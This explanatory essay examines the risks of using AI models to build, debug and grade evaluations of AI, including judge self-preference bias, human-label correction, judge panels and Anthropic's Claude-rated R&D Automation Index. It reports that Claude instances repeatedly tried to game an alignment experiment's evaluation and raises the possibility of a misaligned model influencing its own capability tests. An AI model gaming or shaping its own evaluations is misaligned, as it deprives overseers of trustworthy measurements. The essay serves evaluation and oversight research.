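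Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the system card, the safety document published with the model in February 2026. In the card, Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the tools meant to measure its capabilities.

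Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It believes its standard training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in the model. Relying on that lack of evidence is partly circular if the model had debugged the software used to test for those goals. Anthropic also had other evidence, including outside testing. An internal team that had not run the capability evaluations reviewed the findings.

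Both reasons concern the model's possible goals, so neither rules out an ordinary bug. The card comes closer to addressing bugs when it warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It says Anthropic is monitoring this risk and developing mitigations, but the passage doesn't name any.

A bug in the automated tests would probably have had a limited effect on Anthropic's judgment of whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model had roughly reached the scores at which benchmarks could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. The judgment therefore depended less on the software but more on a small group of the company's own employees.

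### A judge that is easier on its own family

An AI judge sometimes grades answers from its own model family. According to the online reference page *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 was on the panel that graded proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad in Anthropic's evaluation of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Suppose a judge from H's family grades both systems. It passes every correct answer, but it also passes 30% of H's wrong answers and 10% of K's.

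| | Correct answers | Wrong answers that the judge passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 60% | 30% of 40%, or 12% | 72% |
| K | 60% | 10% of 40%, or 4% | 64% |

With 100 answers from each system, the 8-point gap has a standard error of 6.6 points, and a careful reader would attribute it to chance. With 10,000 answers from each, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the gap looks certain. The extra judgments measure the judge's leniency more precisely but don't correct it. Because the evaluator has used only one judge, the error from that choice doesn't average out.

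The judge can favour H without recognising its answers or intending to help it. If both models learned the same mistake, the judge will accept answers that contain it. The 12 points are then a fixed test error. They can turn into gaming if the developer uses this judge's scores to train H, because training will reinforce the kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts.

A higher pass rate for H's wrong answers does not prove favouritism either. H's mistakes may be subtler than K's, so that any judge would miss more of them. The evaluator can check by giving the same answers to a judge from K's family. If that judge passes more of K's wrong answers than H's, each judge favours its own family. If it also passes 30% of H's wrong answers and 10% of K's, H's mistakes are more convincing, and replacing the judge will not help.

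### Correcting the judge with human labels

People can measure the judge's error by marking a random sample of answers from each system. The evaluator then subtracts that error from the full score:

corrected score = judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample)

On H's sample, the judge passes about 72% of the answers and the people pass 60%, so the correction is 12 points. On K's sample, the correction is 4 points. After correction, both systems score 60%. The evaluator has to measure the error separately for each system, because pooling the two samples would give an average error of 8 points. Subtracting that from both scores would leave 64% and 56%, with the false gap unchanged.

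Truong and Koyejo discuss combining human and automated judgments, a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which reduces the number of human labels needed. If people mark 200 answers from each system and the judge marks 10,000 others from each, the corrected scores have standard errors of 2.3 points for H and 1.5 for K. Using the 200 human labels alone would give 3.5 points for each. Matching the combined method without the judge would take about 440 human labels for H and 1,100 for K. The reduction is larger for K because the judge makes fewer mistakes on K's answers.

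The correction fails if a model from H's family helped to make the human labels. This can happen easily, for example when people see the judge's verdict first and only change it if they notice a mistake. Suppose they notice all, half or none of the wrong answers that the judge passed:

| Wrong passes that people notice | Measured error, H and K | Corrected score, H and K | Apparent agreement between judge and people on H's answers |
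|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 and 4 points | 60% and 60% | 88% |
| Half | 6 and 2 points | 66% and 62% | 94% |
| None | 0 and 0 points | 72% and 64% | 100% |

The judge appears more accurate as the labels get worse. An evaluator who reports 94% agreement with human experts may therefore have a worse check than one who reports 88%. The same thing happens if a model drafts the reference solutions that people grade against, or removes "ambiguous" answers from the sample before they see it.

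Human marking is safer when reviewers can't see the judge's verdict and don't know which system wrote the answers. Reviewers can still miss errors, particularly in long proofs or large programs. Evaluators can estimate how often this happens by planting answers they know are wrong. If reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, they could still be missing up to about 14% of errors of that kind. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's real ones, so the true miss rate could be higher.

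### Judges from other families

Real judges do seem to favour models that resemble them. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes experiments by Goel and colleagues (2025), who developed CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' errors are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so CAPA counts only the agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce.

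When language models judged other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for differences in performance. Without that control, the higher scores may simply have reflected that capable models both resemble a capable judge and perform better. But the control can only remove differences that the performance measure captured. If models similar to the judge also explained their answers more clearly, they could deserve part of the remaining preference.

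The finding suggests that a judge's similarity to the tested system matters more than who developed the judge. An outside judge still helps in many cases. If a judge from a third family passed 18% of H's wrong answers and 14% of K's, the scores would be 67.2% and 65.6%, reducing the false gap from 8 points to 1.6. If a judge from K's family instead had the opposite bias to the one from H's, averaging their scores would give both systems 68%. This would make the ranking fair but leave both scores 8 points too high.

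A panel can reduce this remaining inflation if its members make different mistakes. Consider three judges that each pass 20% of wrong answers, with a majority deciding:

| Relation between the judges' mistakes | Wrong answers that a majority passes | Score of a system that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10.4% | 64.2% |
| Half of each judge's mistakes common to all three | 13.1% | 65.2% |
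| All mistakes common to all three | 20% | 68% |

Adding more judges would eventually bring the score down to 60% if their mistakes were unrelated. If all the judges shared half of their mistakes, the score would never fall below 64%, because every judge would accept the same one in ten wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues compared more than 130 language models and found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. If this continues, judges from other model families will provide less protection in the tests where evaluators most need it. The result does not show how quickly that protection would weaken for essays or long agent transcripts, because the researchers say their similarity measure, CAPA, still needs to be extended to free-text answers.

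Agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are right, because a mistake they all share produces no disagreement. Messing's method of dividing up the variance can show that one judge is generally stricter than the rest, or that judges disagree about particular answers. But it cannot show which judge is correct without outside evidence, such as human labels or questions with known answers.

### Claude rates Claude's share of the work

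Model judges also produce figures about the developer itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced the R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the index's scale, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction with human oversight. The share of work at this level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

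Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rating model may give Claude too much credit, for instance because the record contains Claude's code but not the conversation in which a researcher suggested the idea. It could also give Claude too little credit if it mistakes a routine approval for real human direction.

Even a low error rate could noticeably change the level of the index. If the true share of AL4 work were 20%, a rater that recognised all of it and wrongly promoted 7.5% of the rest to AL4 would produce an index of 26%. The rise since February is harder to attribute to a lenient rater. The index was below 1% in February, but it would have been at least 7.5% if the same rater had made errors at that rate then.

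However, this argument assumes that the rater's error rate stayed the same. More than 90% of the work now involves AI at least as a collaborator, and work to which people and AI both contribute heavily is easier to misclassify than work with almost no AI. A newer model might also rate the same work differently. Anthropic could test both possibilities by having people and the August raters rate a mix of February and August work without seeing the dates.

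Comparing developers would be more difficult. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic intends for other developers to be able to reproduce the method and for third parties to validate the results. If each developer used its own models as raters, a difference between two companies' results could come from the raters, just as the gap between H and K came from the judge. To detect this, both companies' raters and people from neither company would need to mark some of the same material. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

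### Why developers use their models anyway

Much of this work is too large for people to do alone. Business Today reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026. A person who spent one second on each would need about 32 years without a break. Anthropic's automated systems pick out about 50 high-priority cases a week for human reviewers. Testing also requires a lot of reading. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified 25 times, which produced 12,500 attempts.

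Speed is another reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. An evaluation that arrives after a release cannot inform the decision to release, so a slower test made entirely by people can be less useful than a quick one with some known error.

Models may also do parts of the job better than the available people. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which a weak AI model had to teach a stronger one to tell good answers from bad. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of the gap in five more days, for about $18,000.

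The experiment also gives reasons for caution. The Claude instances repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic says the problem suited automation unusually well because it had a single, objectively measurable goal. Writing a good test has no such goal, because nobody can fully score a test without already knowing what it should have found.

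People should therefore keep some parts of the work for themselves. A model can draft a thousand tasks if people check a random sample of the answer keys and decide which topics the test must cover. It can propose changes to the evaluation software if someone who understands each change approves it and the evaluator reruns several older systems before and after. A change that raises the scores of only one model family needs an explanation. The tested model should not help label the sample used to check its judge, because every other correction depends on those labels.

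Anthropic has endorsed some of these measures. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company advises evaluators to validate AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Documentation is especially useful here if it lists which model wrote, repaired or judged each part of the test, because readers cannot otherwise tell which scores to doubt.

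### Outside evaluators

A developer that checks its own labels still decides what to check and what to publish. In a review also titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's response to the debugging passage in the system card. Wildeford credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail, but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. Anthropic has since said it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index.

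METR's work at Anthropic in October 2026 shows what outsiders can add when they have access to a private version of a company's report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

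Readers can check little of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. For a disputed measure such as the automation index, a second outside team could independently rate the same confidential sample. The two teams could then publish how often they agreed with each other and with Claude,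 without revealing the work itself.
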